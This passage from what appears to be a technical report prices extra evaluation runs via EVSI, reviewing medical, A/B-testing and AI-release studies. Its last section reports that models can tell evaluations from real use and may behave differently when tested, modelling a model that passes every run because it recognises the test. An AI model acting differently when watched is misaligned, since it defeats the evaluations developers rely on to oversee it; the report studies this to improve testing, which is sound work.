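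The corrected method is less accurate for small studies because it approximates the posterior mean, the posterior variance and the shape of the net benefit function, and all three approximations get worse with less data. For example, it estimates the variance from the Fisher information in the new data and ignores the prior. With normal data and a prior worth ten patients, this estimate is a third too high for a study of 30 patients and three times the correct value for a study of five, before Li and colleagues adjust its average.

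The limit of 30 therefore probably depends on the strength of the prior. Thirty patients is three times the prior's weight in this model, so the comparable test in example A would have 300 runs. A developer who took 30 as a general rule would apply the correction to tests with 0.3 expected failures.

Shape error is small for priors like these when the decision is close. Suppose a release decision had a Beta(2, 8) prior, a linear net benefit and a break-even rate of 20%, equal to the prior mean. The rescaling method would overstate EVSI by about 6% for five runs and by about 0.1% for fifty. But with a break-even rate of 10%, ten runs would have an EVSI of zero, because even ten passes would lower the expected failure rate only to 10%. The rescaling method would still value them at 16% of the value of perfect information. Accuracy in the Markov model therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy for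 the same prior in a different decision.

### Four functions with exact answers

In a second set of experiments, Li and colleagues removed shape error completely by using the normal prior and normal data of the previous section's quadratic example for every unknown. They tried four incremental net benefit functions:

- $-100+5000\theta$
- $-1000+5000\theta^2$
- $-500+5000\theta^4$
- $-1500+5000\theta_1^2+5000\theta_2^4$, with two independent unknowns

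For each one, they drew 100,000 values from the prior and estimated EVSI for sample sizes from 10 to 300. The benchmark used the exact posterior mean of net benefit for every simulated data set.

All the methods were accurate for the linear function. For the other three, Li and colleagues write that the conventional method "largely overestimates EVSI". The regression method's estimates were also too high for the two functions with a fourth power, which they attribute to a regression curve that could not fit such a nonlinear relationship. They report that only the corrected method matched the benchmark for all four functions.

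The previous section worked through the quadratic function. The same kind of calculation for the third function, with its fourth power, gives these values:

| Observations | Exact EVSI | Term-wise | Plug-in | Second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 234 | 261 | 150 | 283 |
| 30 | 296 | 307 | 296 | 305 |
| 50 | 311 | 318 | 345 | 315 |
| 100 | 324 | 328 | 343 | 325 |
| Perfect information | 338 | 338 | 338 | 338 |

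The last column doesn't fit the reported match at small sample sizes. If $\theta$ has posterior mean $\mu$ and posterior variance $\tau$, the posterior mean of $\theta^4$ is $\mu^4+6\mu^2\tau+3\tau^2$. A second-order Taylor series gives only the first two terms. With ten observations, the third term amounts to 67 dollars of net benefit, and omitting it makes the EVSI 21% too high, which is a larger error than the term-wise version makes. At 30 observations, the corrected and term-wise values are almost the same. The correction is clearly better only for larger samples, unless the code that Li and colleagues ran contains more than their printed formula.

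### Which version did they test?

In another mismatch between the text and the results, Li and colleagues describe the plug-in version, as the previous section noted, but the overestimation they report for the quadratic function fits the term-wise version.

The code in *R/evsi.R* and the notes to *feralaes/VOI-Gaussian-Approximation* also point to the term-wise version, as does a 2020 comparison by Heath and colleagues, which both developers of the method co-authored.

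None of this code is the script that produced the 2024 plots, so it can't settle the question by itself. The plots' vertical axes provide better evidence. For the quadratic function, the labels are at 350, 400 and 450. The plug-in value for ten observations is 234, and an axis long enough to show it would also need labels at 300 and 250. For the third function, the labels start at 250 and are 25 apart, so the plug-in value of 150 would be off the axis too. The term-wise values fit on both axes. Li and colleagues therefore almost certainly tested the term-wise version, and their finding of overestimation applies to that version.

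The word "largely" fits only for small samples. For the quadratic function, the term-wise version is 22% too high at 10 observations, 8% at 30 and 2.5% at 100. For the third function, the errors at the same sample sizes are about 11%, 4% and 1%.

### Four fast methods on three health models

Heath and colleagues compared the rescaling method with three other fast methods on three previously published health models. Their group included developers of all four methods.

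The regression method, from Mark Strong and colleagues, is the one in the voi package. It predicts net benefit from a summary of each simulated data set. Importance weighting, from Nicolas Menzies, also simulates data sets, but for each one it averages the net benefits of all the prior draws, giving more weight to draws that make the data more likely. The third method, moment matching, described earlier and developed by Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, uses a few dozen nested simulations to estimate how far to shrink the draws of net benefit.

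These were the computing times in minutes:

| Model | Nested simulation | Rescaling | Regression | Importance weighting | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 60,480 | 7.47 | 6.45 | 4.45 | 1.48 |
| Chronic pain | 223,200 | 22.27 | 12.05 | 86 | 2.46 |
| Colorectal cancer | Not run | 7.17 | 27.24 | 91 | 492 |

Nested simulation took the equivalent of 42 days for the first model and 155 for the second, summed over all processor cores. It ran on a rented cloud machine, while the other methods ran on an ordinary computer, so the ratios of their running times are only rough. Importance weighting also looks faster than it would with all the prior draws, because it used only a fraction of them. For the chemotherapy model it used 20,000 of the 100,000 draws, and Heath and colleagues say that using all of them would have taken more than two hours.

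The chemotherapy model compares standard treatment with a new drug that has fewer side effects. The planned trial has 150 patients in each group and measures six outcomes, including side effects, hospital stays, deaths and recovery times. Heath and colleagues ran each fast method 200 times with the same prior draws and recorded the range of the middle 95% of its estimates. They used the estimate from nested simulation, with 100,000 simulated trials and 100,000 posterior draws per trial, as the true value.

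All four methods came close to this benchmark, but only the interval for moment matching contained it. Each interval shows how much a method's estimate varies between simulation runs, so a method whose interval misses the benchmark has a bias that more runs won't remove. Moment matching had the most variable estimates, which made its interval more likely to contain the benchmark. The rescaling method's bias could come from the normal approximation or from the underlying regression. Heath and colleagues found it hard to fit a regression with six inputs and had to check plots of its errors.

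The chronic pain model compares morphine with a new treatment. The planned study sends questionnaires to 10 to 150 patients, of whom about 69% reply, to measure quality of life in two health states. All the methods again came close to the benchmark. The intervals for moment matching and importance weighting contained it at every study size, while those for rescaling and regression each missed it at least once. Regression had the narrowest intervals, but its results depended on how the analyst summarized the data. It gave the wrong EVSI with the ordinary mean and variance of the answers, and worked only with geometric means suited to the beta distribution. Pass-or-fail runs with a single failure rate don't have this problem, because the number of failures contains all the information about the rate.

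This model also helps show whether the missing square root affected the results. Heath and colleagues print the rescaling factor as $n/(n+n_0)$, without the square root, as does the guide by Kunst and colleagues. Quality-of-life weights are at most 1 and the prior standard deviation is 10% of the mean, so the prior standard deviation is at most 0.1. Individual answers have a standard deviation of at least 0.3. The prior is therefore worth at least nine replies ($n_0 \geq 9$), while a study of ten patients would get about seven. The printed factor would have made that study's EVSI at least a third too low. The rescaling estimates stayed close to the benchmark, so the code probably included the square root.

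The colorectal cancer model evaluates a screening programme, and the planned study would examine 5 to 1,500 people for early growths. Nested simulation would have taken too long to run, so there was no benchmark to compare the four methods against. The methods mostly agreed, but Heath and colleagues say they "cannot assert that these EVSI estimates are 'correct.'" Three of the methods use a regression fitted to the same prior draws, so they could share an error.

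### Choosing between the methods

Each method was slow or inaccurate under different conditions, and these matter more for choosing one than the small differences in accuracy.

Importance weighting requires a formula for the likelihood of the data, but no summary of them. In the cancer model, its estimate for 1,500 people was wrong because the likelihood of so much data was close to zero for the simulated draws. Working with logarithms would stop a computer from rounding these likelihoods to zero, but a large test would still give nearly all the weight to a few draws. A developer who plans thousands of runs should therefore use another method or a very large number of prior draws.

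Moment matching was the fastest method for the first two models and the slowest for the third, where it needed 250,000 runs of a slow model. It suits a developer who can calculate net benefit quickly. It requires the same Bayesian analysis the developer would run on the real results, so it can handle missing data and unusual test designs.

Regression is usually the safer choice for a small test or a curved net benefit function, if the analyst has a good summary of the data and checks the fit. Li and colleagues recommend it over their corrected method for very small samples. The main drawback of regression is that the analyst has to simulate new data for each test size.

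The rescaling method is best for comparing many test sizes, because it estimates $n_0$ only once. Most of its computing time in the 2020 comparison probably went into estimating $n_0$ by nested sampling. Li and colleagues published a regression estimate of $n_0$ in 2025 that avoids nested sampling, so the method should now be much faster than it was in that comparison. A developer could use rescaling to compare all the affordable sizes and then check the best one with regression.

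Heath and colleagues warn that even a small error in the estimated value per patient can change a recommendation, because funders multiply that value by the number of patients. The same applies to a widely used AI model. If ten million uses depend on the release decision, an error of a tenth of a cent per use adds up to $10,000, the price of 20 runs at $500 each.

### Conditions outside the experiments

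Failures are often rarer in an AI developer's problem than in these experiments. In the Markov model, the prior means for the failure probabilities are 20% and 30%. In the 2025 trials of $n_0$ estimation, the rarest pass-or-fail outcome had a mean of about 20%. The chemotherapy trial counts deaths, which may be rare, but it also measures five other outcomes, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of a rare one.

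The priors are also much less skewed than those in the release examples. The most skewed prior in the Markov model has a skewness of 0.83, compared with 1.94 for the Beta(1, 99) prior of examples A and B. The exact calculations for A and B are better evidence about rare failures than any of the medical comparisons, and in them the rescaling method did badly only for small tests in A.

The four functions with exact answers are also easy because they start very close to a tie, with prior means within about a twentieth of a prior standard deviation of zero. The prior mean is half a standard deviation from zero in example A and about four standard deviations from zero in example B. Distance from a tie can greatly increase the error, as it did when the constant in the quadratic function changed from −1000 to −500.

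The experiments also measured errors in EVSI rather than in the recommended test size. Li and colleagues argue for correcting the bias because it can lead to poor study designs, but they did not add a cost per observation and compare the sizes each method would choose. Heath and colleagues compared EVSI values at sizes they had fixed in advance.

For the function with the fourth power, the term-wise version is only 4% too high at 30 observations, but it underestimates the value of further testing, as it did for the quadratic function. Going from 30 to 100 observations is worth 28 dollars, but the term-wise version gives 21, about a quarter too low. If the extra 70 observations cost 25 dollars, an analyst using that version would turn them down and miss a net gain of about three dollars.

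An analyst can check for this error by running regression or nested simulation with the same prior draws at the recommended size, a smaller one and a larger one. The differences between the three values show whether extra runs are worth their cost.

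## Studies that priced a test before running it

The published studies closest to an AI release examine a medical prediction model, several pilots of AI systems, and the product tests that internet companies run on their users. Some use real data, and others use invented cases.

### A risk model in a new country

Sadatsafavi and colleagues asked whether US doctors should rely on a model, built from patients elsewhere, that predicts who will die within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted the model to 17,796 non-US patients from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs. They then picked 500 of the trial's 23,034 US patients at random, treated them as the only evidence of how well the model worked in the US, and calculated what a larger US sample would be worth.

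The decision-maker can treat no one, treat the patients whom the model rates as high risk, or treat everyone. Let $p$ be the share of patients who die, $s$ the model's sensitivity (the share of those deaths that it flags) and $c$ its specificity (the share of survivors that it leaves unflagged). Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. At a risk threshold of 2%, the other two choices have net benefits per patient of

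$$\text{NB}_{\text{model}} = ps - \frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{49}, \qquad \text{NB}_{\text{all}} = p - \frac{1-p}{49}.$$

The 49 comes from the 2% threshold. Someone who is just willing to treat a patient with a 2% risk of death must think that one true positive, a correctly flagged death, is worth as much as avoiding 0.98/0.02 = 49 unnecessary treatments.

In the pilot sample, the model flagged 41 of the 43 patients who died and 310 of the 457 who survived. With flat priors, these counts give nearly equal expected net benefits, 0.0692 for using the model and 0.0690 for treating everyone. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, which is estimated from only 43 deaths.

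At this threshold, EVPI was 0.00125 true positives per patient, and the EVSI of 1,000 more patients was 0.00101. Across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the US each year, the 1,000-patient study would gain the equivalent of 806 true positives or 39,500 avoided false positives, and perfect information would gain 1,004 true positives. EVSI increased little beyond 4,000 patients. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, EVPI was zero, so a validation study of any size would have had no value for that decision.

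The closed-form normal method gives nearly the same answers from the pilot counts, about 0.00128 for perfect information and 0.00102 for 1,000 patients. It works well here because the options are nearly tied, which is when errors in the assumed shape of the distribution matter least. By the same formula, 4,000 patients would provide 94% of the value of perfect information, consistent with the flattening of the curve.

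Sadatsafavi and colleagues compared three algorithms:

- The bootstrap gives random weights to the pilot patients to create a possible US population, draws the future study from it, and pools the study with the pilot before choosing. It can imitate complications such as missing data.
- The beta-binomial algorithm, described earlier, was more than 30 times faster than the bootstrap.
- The general algorithm uses importance weighting and accepts any prior that the analyst can sample from.

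With a million simulations, the bootstrap and the beta-binomial algorithm had simulation errors below 1%. The general algorithm's error was above 30% with 100 prior draws and still above 10% with 1,000.

The bootstrap is unreliable for AI evaluations when the pilot contains no failures. If none of 200 pilot runs fails, every population resampled from them has a failure rate of zero, so release always looks like the right decision and further testing has an EVSI of zero. Sadatsafavi and colleagues describe a similar problem when a pilot puts sensitivity or specificity at exactly 0 or 1, and suggest fixing it with a flat Beta(1, 1) prior.

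They deliberately put no price on a true positive, so their results don't give a best sample size. In their view, converting everything to money would require a much larger analysis and perhaps more data. A developer that can't agree on a loss per failure could likewise express EVSI as the number of failures a test is expected to prevent. It would still have to decide how many prevented failures justify the test's cost.

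### AI pilots under a release rule

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, applies EVSI to AI systems directly, but every case is invented. A company is considering several AI tools and must decide which ones to try out before expanding their use. For each one, a closed-form normal calculation gives the value of a pilot of a stated size:

| Tool | Pilot cost | EVPI | EVSI | Recommendation |
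|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund recommender | 80,000 | 157,211 | 151,051 | Fund |
| Knowledge assistant | 70,000 | 227,354 | 226,455 | Fund |
| Reconciliation tool | 60,000 | 111,678 | 110,154 | Fund |
| Refunds with human approval | 140,000 | 341,766 | 335,104 | Redesign first |
| Autonomous refunds | 200,000 | 88,629 | 86,105 | No live pilot |

(All values are in dollars.)

EVSI is at least 96% of EVPI in every row. Bickel's comparison showed that EVSI in the normal model is at most $\sqrt v$ times EVPI. For the refund recommender, $v$ must therefore be at least 0.92, so the pilot carries at least 12 times as much information as the prior.

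That is plausible if the only uncertainty is random variation between cases, the only noise in the calculation as Srivastava describes it. But the recommender's pilot handles 300 cases a day, and the company wants to expand to 1,644. Elsewhere, Srivastava treats how well the effect carries over to the larger volume as a separate assumption, supported by eight weekly observations. The decision to expand holds if 70% of the pilot's effect survives at that volume, but not if only 50% does. A pilot that doesn't resolve this uncertainty can't provide 96% of the value of perfect information about the expansion, so these EVSI figures are probably too high.

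One of Srivastava's other models has a much larger gap. A control has to stop unsafe refunds before the company pays them. At the proposed volume, a control that caught nothing would let through $1,200,120 in losses a year. Company policy allows $300,000, so the control must catch at least 75%. The prior for the share it catches is Beta(14, 6), with a mean of 70%. Expansion would bring an operating gain of $1.5 million, but the company may expand only if the posterior mean reaches 75%. The test consists of 59 seeded attempts, which are unsafe requests that staff plant to see whether the control catches them.

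The published EVPI is $1,139,964 and the EVSI is $364,648, or 32% of the EVPI. The inputs suggest that the gap arises because only the EVSI calculation applies the decision rule, under which the company expands only if the control catches at least 46 of the 59 attempts, rather than because the sample is small. The EVPI equals 1,500,000 − 0.3 × 1,200,120, which is the average value of expanding regardless of how many attempts the control catches. Expanding would earn $299,880 even with a useless control, so a company that knew the truth and could ignore the rule would always expand.

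Applying the rule to both calculations gives a very different comparison:

| Information | Rule applied? | Value (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | No | 1,139,964 |
| Perfect | Yes | about 421,000 |
| 59 attempts | Yes | 364,648 |
| 5 attempts | Yes | about 244,300 |
| 4 attempts or fewer | Yes | 0 |

The rule accounts for about $719,000 of the gap, and sampling error accounts for only $57,000. Under the rule, 59 attempts provide 87% of the value of perfect information. The company would expand anyway if there were no rule, and even perfect information would then be worth nothing.

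The last two rows show another minimum useful test size, in this case five attempts. Five catches out of five raise the posterior mean to 76%, while four out of four leave it just below the required level. Five attempts are worth two-thirds as much as 59. Srivastava's full framework is stricter than this model because it credits the control with only the lower end of a confidence interval. Since every expansion is profitable in these dollar terms, a stricter rule would lower the EVSI of the same 59 attempts.

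A release rule can even make EVSI negative. The proof that information never hurts assumes that the decision-maker can ignore it, and a binding rule removes that option. If the prior mean were 80%, the control would pass without a test, and a disappointing result would block an expansion that was still worth more than a million dollars on average. By its own figures, the company would then do better not to run the test. An AI developer with a fixed safety threshold has the same incentive to skip testing unless its policy requires the test. Checking the loss function is a better fix than requiring the test, since a company that really wants to forgo a million dollars to meet the threshold must care about some harm that the $200 per unsafe refund leaves out.

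For the tool that issues refunds with human approval, a pilot is worth nothing to the release decision because no result could lead to approval. Company policy accepts a risk rating no worse than "high", and at the proposed volume the tool would be rated "critical" even with every required control working. The pilot's EVSI of $335,104, the highest in the first table and more than twice its cost, was therefore calculated for a release that the policy forbids. An earlier version of Srivastava's software recommended funding the pilot. The current version recommends redesigning the tool for a smaller role and then reconsidering, but gives no EVSI for that role.

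### Rare extremes and small tests

In an A/B test, an internet company shows a product change to a random group of users and compares that group with the rest. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, asked whether a company should run a few large tests or many small ones. They found that the answer depends on the tails of the prior, that is, on how probable very large effects are.

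*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), a draft of that article, explains why. If the chance of an effect larger than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$ when $x$ is large, a small $\alpha$ means a fat tail, with a real chance of enormous effects. Under a normal distribution, that chance falls faster than $x^{-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$.

A test on $n$ users has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the test is small, the company adopts a change only when the measured effect is many standard errors above zero. It therefore finds nearly all the changes whose true effect exceeds $c\sigma/\sqrt n$ for some multiple $c$ (the draft uses seven), and few of the others. The value of the test is roughly the sum of those large effects:

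$$\int_{c\sigma/\sqrt n}^{\infty} \delta\cdot\delta^{-(\alpha+1)}\,d\delta \;\propto\; n^{(\alpha-1)/2}.$$

The value of one more user is then proportional to $n^{(\alpha-3)/2}$. If $\alpha$ is above 3, this value approaches zero as the test shrinks, so the first users add almost nothing, as in Radner and Stiglitz's theorem. If $\alpha$ is below 3, the value grows without limit as the test shrinks, so the first users add the most. In the draft's illustrations of the two cases, tests of up to 40 million users provide as much as half of the value of perfect information with a fat-tailed prior, but less than 1% with a normal prior of the same mean and scale.

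Azevedo and colleagues analysed 1,466 tests from Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of 19 million users each. For the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, they estimate $\alpha$ at 1.15 in the draft. A test of one million users would provide 75% of the value of a test of 20 million. The rough formula above gives 80% ($20^{-0.075} = 0.80$). Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gains by about 18%.

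These estimates apply to one mature product, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending them to others. Even within Bing, the estimates for two measures of long-term use were close to 4, in the range where small tests are nearly worthless. Faulty experiments can also produce false outliers that look like a fat tail, so Azevedo and colleagues discarded every test with signs of a technical problem. A later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay as well.

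The theorem's underlying point holds for pass-or-fail runs, though the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, since a failure rate can't exceed 100% and the results of a few runs aren't normally distributed. Suppose example B keeps its break-even rate of 5%, but its prior now gives a failure rate of 0.5% with probability 99% and 50% with probability 1%. The mean is still about 1%, and the developer still releases by default. Perfect information is now worth 4.5 million dollars, and a test of just ten runs is worth about 4.4 million, because a model that fails half the time will almost certainly fail at least twice in ten runs. Under example B's original Beta(1, 99) prior, the same ten runs are worth about 11 dollars.

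A developer worried about a rare but drastic defect should therefore run at least a small test, even if it is otherwise confident, but one worried about a failure rate slightly above break-even needs hundreds of runs or more. A developer can't tell these two cases apart from the mean and the prior effective sample size alone, and it can't easily estimate the tail from its own records. Bing had more than a thousand tests of similar changes, and no AI laboratory has released close to that many models.

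In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) apply the closed-form normal formula to a thin-tailed case, a hypothetical firm with 1,000 branches. The firm expects a change to cut revenue by 5%, give or take 5 percentage points. Trying the change in one branch has almost no value, and each extra branch adds more value than the last until the trial covers 18. If a trial in all 1,000 branches would cost 1% of revenue, the best trial size is about 110 branches.

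A company with many ideas may prefer smaller tests even when the tails are thin. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted normal priors to real tests at Netflix to work out how to divide a fixed pool of users. If there are enough ideas, each test should have the size with the highest value per user. In example A, that size was 178 runs. For Netflix, this meant running many more tests, each with fewer users than its current tests have. The result assumes that tests have no costs of their own, and Sudijono and colleagues say such costs complicate it. It also depends on having other ideas to test, so it applies to a developer with several candidate models but not to one with a single finished model.

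### Launch decisions after the data arrive

Other companies use many of the same methods without pricing the test. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether Amazon should launch a new supply-chain policy or roll it back. The experimenters state the relative value of changes in each measure, such as revenue or delivery speed. A statistical model of past experiments provides the prior, the new experiment updates it, and the recommended action is the one with the lower expected loss.

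They tried the approach on more than 70 real experiments and on 20 simulated ones. In the simulations, they shuffled which items received the new policy, so that the true effect was zero. Using past experiments reduced the average squared error by more than 90% on all three measures. This setting favours the method, because it pulls estimates towards a prior mean near zero and the true effect was zero.

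In one of the real experiments, launching was the wrong choice under every reasonable trade-off between the two measures. In another, the choice depended on how much Amazon was willing to invest for each unit of improvement in customer experience. More data on the policy's effects would not have settled that amount, so the people responsible have to agree on it, as they do on the loss per failure in a model release.

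The printed loss function needs correcting before it is used to value a test, because it counts the policy's benefit $G$ twice, as a gain from launching and as a loss from rolling back. With a launch cost of $c_1$ and a roll-back cost of $c_0$, the resulting rule is to launch if $2G > c_1 - c_0$, so a policy could pass with a benefit only slightly more than half its extra cost. The two real examples avoid the problem because Ng and Imbens assume equal costs in them. With the double counting removed, net benefit is a weighted sum of normally distributed effects, so the closed-form normal method could give the EVSI of the next experiment with little extra work. Ng and Imbens don't take that step, though they suggest using past results to decide when to stop an experiment.

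Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), from universities and technology companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, set out a similar principle for AI products without the arithmetic. Their paper, *From More to Better*, argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making. Some evaluations help developers find and fix a weakness, while others look for rare, damaging failures that could each block a launch. The paper also describes tests that Netflix runs to learn how users behave, which will never lead to a launch whatever the results. Such a test has an EVSI of zero for the launch decision.

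None of these studies reports an AI laboratory or a testing institute choosing the size of a frontier-model evaluation by EVSI.

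## How real AI evaluations change the value of extra runs

The formulas so far treat every run as an independent, unbiased observation of the failure rate in deployment. Real evaluations usually repeat a limited set of tasks, under conditions that differ from deployment, with a cap on each run's computation. These differences affect $v$, the share of the prior variance that a test is expected to remove, and therefore EVSI.

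### Repeating the same tasks

Suppose an evaluation has $J$ tasks and runs each one $K$ times. Some tasks are harder than others, so the average score varies between tasks, with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Repeats of one task also differ by chance, with variance $\sigma_w^2$. If the tasks are a random sample of the model's future uses, the overall average varies around the true rate with variance

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{JK}.$$

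More repeats shrink only the second term. Dividing the variance of a single run on a fresh task, $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2$, by the whole expression gives $n_{\text{eff}}$, the number of independent runs the test is equivalent to. This number replaces $n$ in the earlier formula, so $v = n_{\text{eff}}/(n_{\text{eff}}+n_0)$.

With variances of 0.09 between tasks and 0.16 within them, the average score from running 50 tasks 20 times each has a variance of 0.0018 + 0.00016 = 0.00196. A single run has a variance of 0.25, so the 1,000 runs are as informative as 0.25 / 0.00196 ≈ 128 independent runs. The last column below assumes a prior worth 100 runs, normal distributions and a developer who is indifferent between releasing and holding back, in which case EVSI is $\sqrt v$ times EVPI.

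| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | EVSI as a share of EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 58% |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 128 | 75% |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 133 | 76% |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 139 | 76% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 255 | 85% |

A developer that entered 1,000 runs into the formula would expect to get 95% of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). But if it had already run 50 tasks 20 times each, another 1,000 runs of those tasks would add almost nothing, while 1,000 runs on 50 new tasks could be worth the cost.

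New tasks cost money to write and check. If each task costs $c_p$ and each run $c_g$, the number of repeats that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

When a task costs as much as nine runs, this gives four runs per task. The budget for 50 tasks run 20 times each would then pay for 111 tasks run four times each. That would provide as much information as about 213 independent runs, compared with 128 for the original 50 tasks.

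Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. Averaged over the models, about 80% of problems gave the same result in all five runs. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for 74% of the variance of a single run, so even unlimited repetition could reduce the variance of the score only by a factor of 1.34. They recommend doing two or three repeats, mainly to estimate the two variances, and using the rest of the budget for new problems. They sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, so repeats could be worth more at higher temperatures.

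*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in scores to "pure repeat effects", but that figure covers differences between whole repeats of a benchmark. Chance variation on individual items would be part of the unexplained variance, which is a quarter of the total and close to the within-problem share Zhou and colleagues found.

Clustering can make a test useless in example A. Suppose that instead of the best test's 415 independent runs, the developer runs 83 tasks five times each, and every task either always causes a failure or never does. The developer then has only 83 independent observations, fewer than the 101 it needs before any result could lead to release, so EVSI is zero and the test costs 207,500 dollars. With the median clustering that Zhou and colleagues measured, the 415 runs would be equivalent to about 104 independent ones, far too few for EVSI to cover that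 cost.

Miscounting the runs does even more harm when the developer interprets the results. After a clean record, a developer that counted 415 independent runs would expect a failure rate of 0.19% and release. The correct expectation is 1/183, or 0.55%, which is above break-even. The chance of a clean record is 54%, and releasing after one loses about 464,500 dollars on average, so the test would leave this developer about 253,000 dollars worse off, even before counting what the test costs. The proof that EVSI is never negative assumes that the developer updates correctly.

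### When the test differs from deployment

Extra tasks help only if they resemble the model's future uses. Let the test average settle on the true failure rate plus a bias, and let $\omega^2$ be the variance of the developer's uncertainty about that bias. (If the developer expects the bias to have a particular size, it can subtract that amount first.) With prior variance $V$ and single-run variance $\sigma^2$, $n$ independent runs give

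$$v = \frac{V}{V+\omega^2+\sigma^2/n}, \qquad \lim_{n\to\infty} v = \frac{V}{V+\omega^2}.$$

However many runs a biased test includes, it never provides more information than $\sigma^2/\omega^2$ unbiased runs, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single run and $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the bias. If single runs have a variance of 0.25 and the bias has a standard deviation of five percentage points, the limit is 100 runs. Halving the standard deviation of the bias raises the limit to 400, so above a certain size it is better to spend money on making the test more realistic than on more runs.

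The rescaling method can overstate the value of a biased test. In example A, a bias with a standard deviation of half a percentage point limits the test to the equivalent of about 392 unbiased runs. Rescaling gives an unlimited test with this bias a value of 744,100 dollars, but if the bias is normally distributed, the correct figure is about 560,000 dollars. This happens because pass-or-fail averages are most precise when failures are rare, which is when A's developer would release, while a bias of fixed size adds as much uncertainty to low failure rates as to high ones. A larger test doesn't remove the rescaling error, because $\sqrt v$ never approaches one here.

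Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a ceiling of the same kind in 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They studied scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. Some models do better with one scaffold and some with another, so a ranking from a few scaffolds may not hold for others. Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. With $n_a$ scaffolds and unlimited tasks, it cannot exceed

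$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. With the scaffolds in their data, infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold were already very reliable, at 0.935 or higher. A developer that tests the exact system it will release can therefore ignore this source of bias, but one whose customers will build their own scaffolds can't.

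### How large is the gap?

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts of evaluations and real conversations to 12 models and asked them which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89.

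*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap at OpenAI. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of its own transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of its production conversations.

These figures don't give $\omega$, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing a model's explicit remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites experiments in which the effect varied in direction between models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues explain that the bias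 could go either way, since a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Developers can look for signs of the problem by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in deployment traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates, except in one evaluation of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

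Even a small chance of recognition matters when the developer is looking for a clean record. Suppose the developer in example A thinks there is a 5% chance that the model recognises the evaluation and passes every run, whatever its failure rate in use. The EVSI of 415 runs then falls from $763,000 to about $474,900. A clean record justifies release only if it has between 128 and 1,554 runs. Beyond that, a model that doesn't recognise the evaluation is so unlikely to pass every run that recognition becomes too plausible an explanation to justify release.

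If the chance that the model recognizes the evaluation is above about 11%, a clean record can't justify release, however long it is. With 415 runs, the developer would hold the model back after no failures but release it after exactly one, because a failure proves that the model was not passing automatically. Real models are unlikely to behave this simply, but the example shows why a long clean record may not be reassuring.

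Williams and colleagues also compared forecast rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates in use. To make the forecasts, they took real conversations with an earlier model, replaced the last reply with one from the new model, and counted the misbehaviour. Across 60 pairs of a release and a type of misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 when based on recent production conversations, and 2.44 when based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The difference gives some idea of how much unrepresentative tasks increase forecast error.

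Extra runs can do little to improve a forecast that is typically off by a factor of 1.75. The relative standard error of a failure count is one divided by the square root of the expected count, so chance alone produces an error of about 1.75 times when the developer expects three failures. If a failure occurs 35 times in 100,000 conversations, the developer needs about 9,000 conversations to expect three. In a much larger sample, nearly all the error comes from the bias, which extra runs don't reduce. This comparison is rough because the measured forecast errors already include some sampling error.

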